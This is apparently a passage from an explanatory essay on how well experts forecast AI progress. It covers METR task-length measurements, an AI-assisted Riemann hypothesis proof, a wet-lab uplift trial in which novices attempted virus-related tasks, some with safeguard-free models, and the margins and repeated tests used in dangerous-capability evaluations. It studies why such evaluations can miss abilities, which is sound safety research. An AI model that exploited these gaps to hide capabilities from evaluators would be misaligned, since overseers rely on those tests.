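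More recent forecasts have again been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed experts in April and May 2026. The median expert expected that by the end of the year, the best model would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success on METR's measure. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Less than three weeks later, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was most of the progress the panel expected for the year.

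The same panel had earlier estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The panel's median was about 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The interviewee, Dan Mayland, said 40%. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified all 17 million lines of the proof with several Lean proof-checkers.

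One success can't show that a panel forecasting 20% was badly calibrated. The question's wording also kept the forecasts down. The prize rules require publication and a two-year wait, so the question can't formally resolve until late 2028 at the earliest. Mayland had named the most likely cause of an underestimate in advance. He said that problems that are extremely hard for people might be relatively easy for a machine, and that he had to stop his own sense of their difficulty from affecting his forecast too much.

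### When people expect too much

Experts have also overestimated AI, particularly how much it would help someone do a job. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe an eight-week experiment run by the nonprofit Active Site in 2025. Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory materials and minimal instructions, and set them three tasks involved in making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models, some without their biological safeguards.

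| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Novices who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off in both columns. Their largest mistake was to greatly overestimate what novices could do without AI. The top grammar students made a similar mistake when they assumed that what was easy for them was easy for their classmates. The virologists predicted a smaller relative benefit from AI than the superforecasters did. There were only 17 virologists, so the comparison between groups is rough.

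Active Site's negative result needs the same care as any other. The percentages amount to about five successes in one group and four in the other. Those counts make the virologists' 40% very unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest benefit. The result applies to novices, who may not have known how to get good work out of a model, and to the models of mid-2025.

The virology and laboratory forecasts are compatible. Experts underestimated how well a model would answer troubleshooting questions and overestimated how much a novice would achieve in the lab with a model.

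In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers overestimated how much AI sped up their own work. The 16 programmers brought 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, but afterwards they still believed AI had reduced it by 20%.

These programmers understood the work, so ignorance of programming can't explain the error. They had no comparison, because nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without. METR had one only because it assigned the tasks at random to be done with or without AI. The trial is also a reason to be cautious about treating users' impressions as evidence of what a model can do.

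In METR's follow-up, reported in early 2026, programmers from the first trial instead took about 18% less time with newer AI tools, though the margin of error included no effect. METR considered the figure unreliable and probably an underestimate of the speedup, because some programmers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for. If the estimate is roughly right, the tools by then gave about the speedup that the programmers had wrongly believed they were getting in 2025.

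### Margins and repeated tests

Because testers know they may have missed something, some set their warning threshold below the capability level they consider dangerous. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, aimed for a model to trigger the warning tests while it was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. Anthropic added another margin by counting a task as passed at a 10% success rate.

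Whether a sixfold buffer is wide enough depends on how much the model could still improve with better elicitation. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the compute. A sixfold buffer would cover only the low end of that range. Evaluators who elicit well have already captured part of the improvement, so the buffer only has to cover the rest.

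A margin helps when a test score is somewhat too low. It would not have helped much with Meta's test, where the score went from 5% to 100%, unless Meta had treated almost any score as alarming. It also can't help with an ability that nobody tested.

Evaluators also repeat their tests. The 2023 policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in tools and fine-tuning. A model that failed an earlier test can pass a later one without having changed, because the later test may use a better scaffold or a larger budget.

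Repeating the same tests adds less confidence than it seems to. In the earlier example, with coverage of 0.8 and a starting probability of 50%, one failure left a 33% chance that the ability was present. If the evaluator repeats the elicitation and grading from scratch with the same list of tests, a second failure reduces that chance to 24%. It never falls below 17%, however many times the model fails, because there is a 20% chance that the list omits the ability. If a second team used its own list after the first failure, one more failure could reduce the chance to 20%, provided the second team's omissions were unrelated to the first team's.

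Evaluators could also create some of the feedback they now lack. With each negative result, they could state the probability that another team will get the same model to pass within a year. After a few dozen forecasts, their Brier scores would show whether they had been overconfident in their negative results, and the resolution component would show whether they had given higher probabilities to the models that later passed. This would require funding other teams to keep trying to elicit capabilities from older models.
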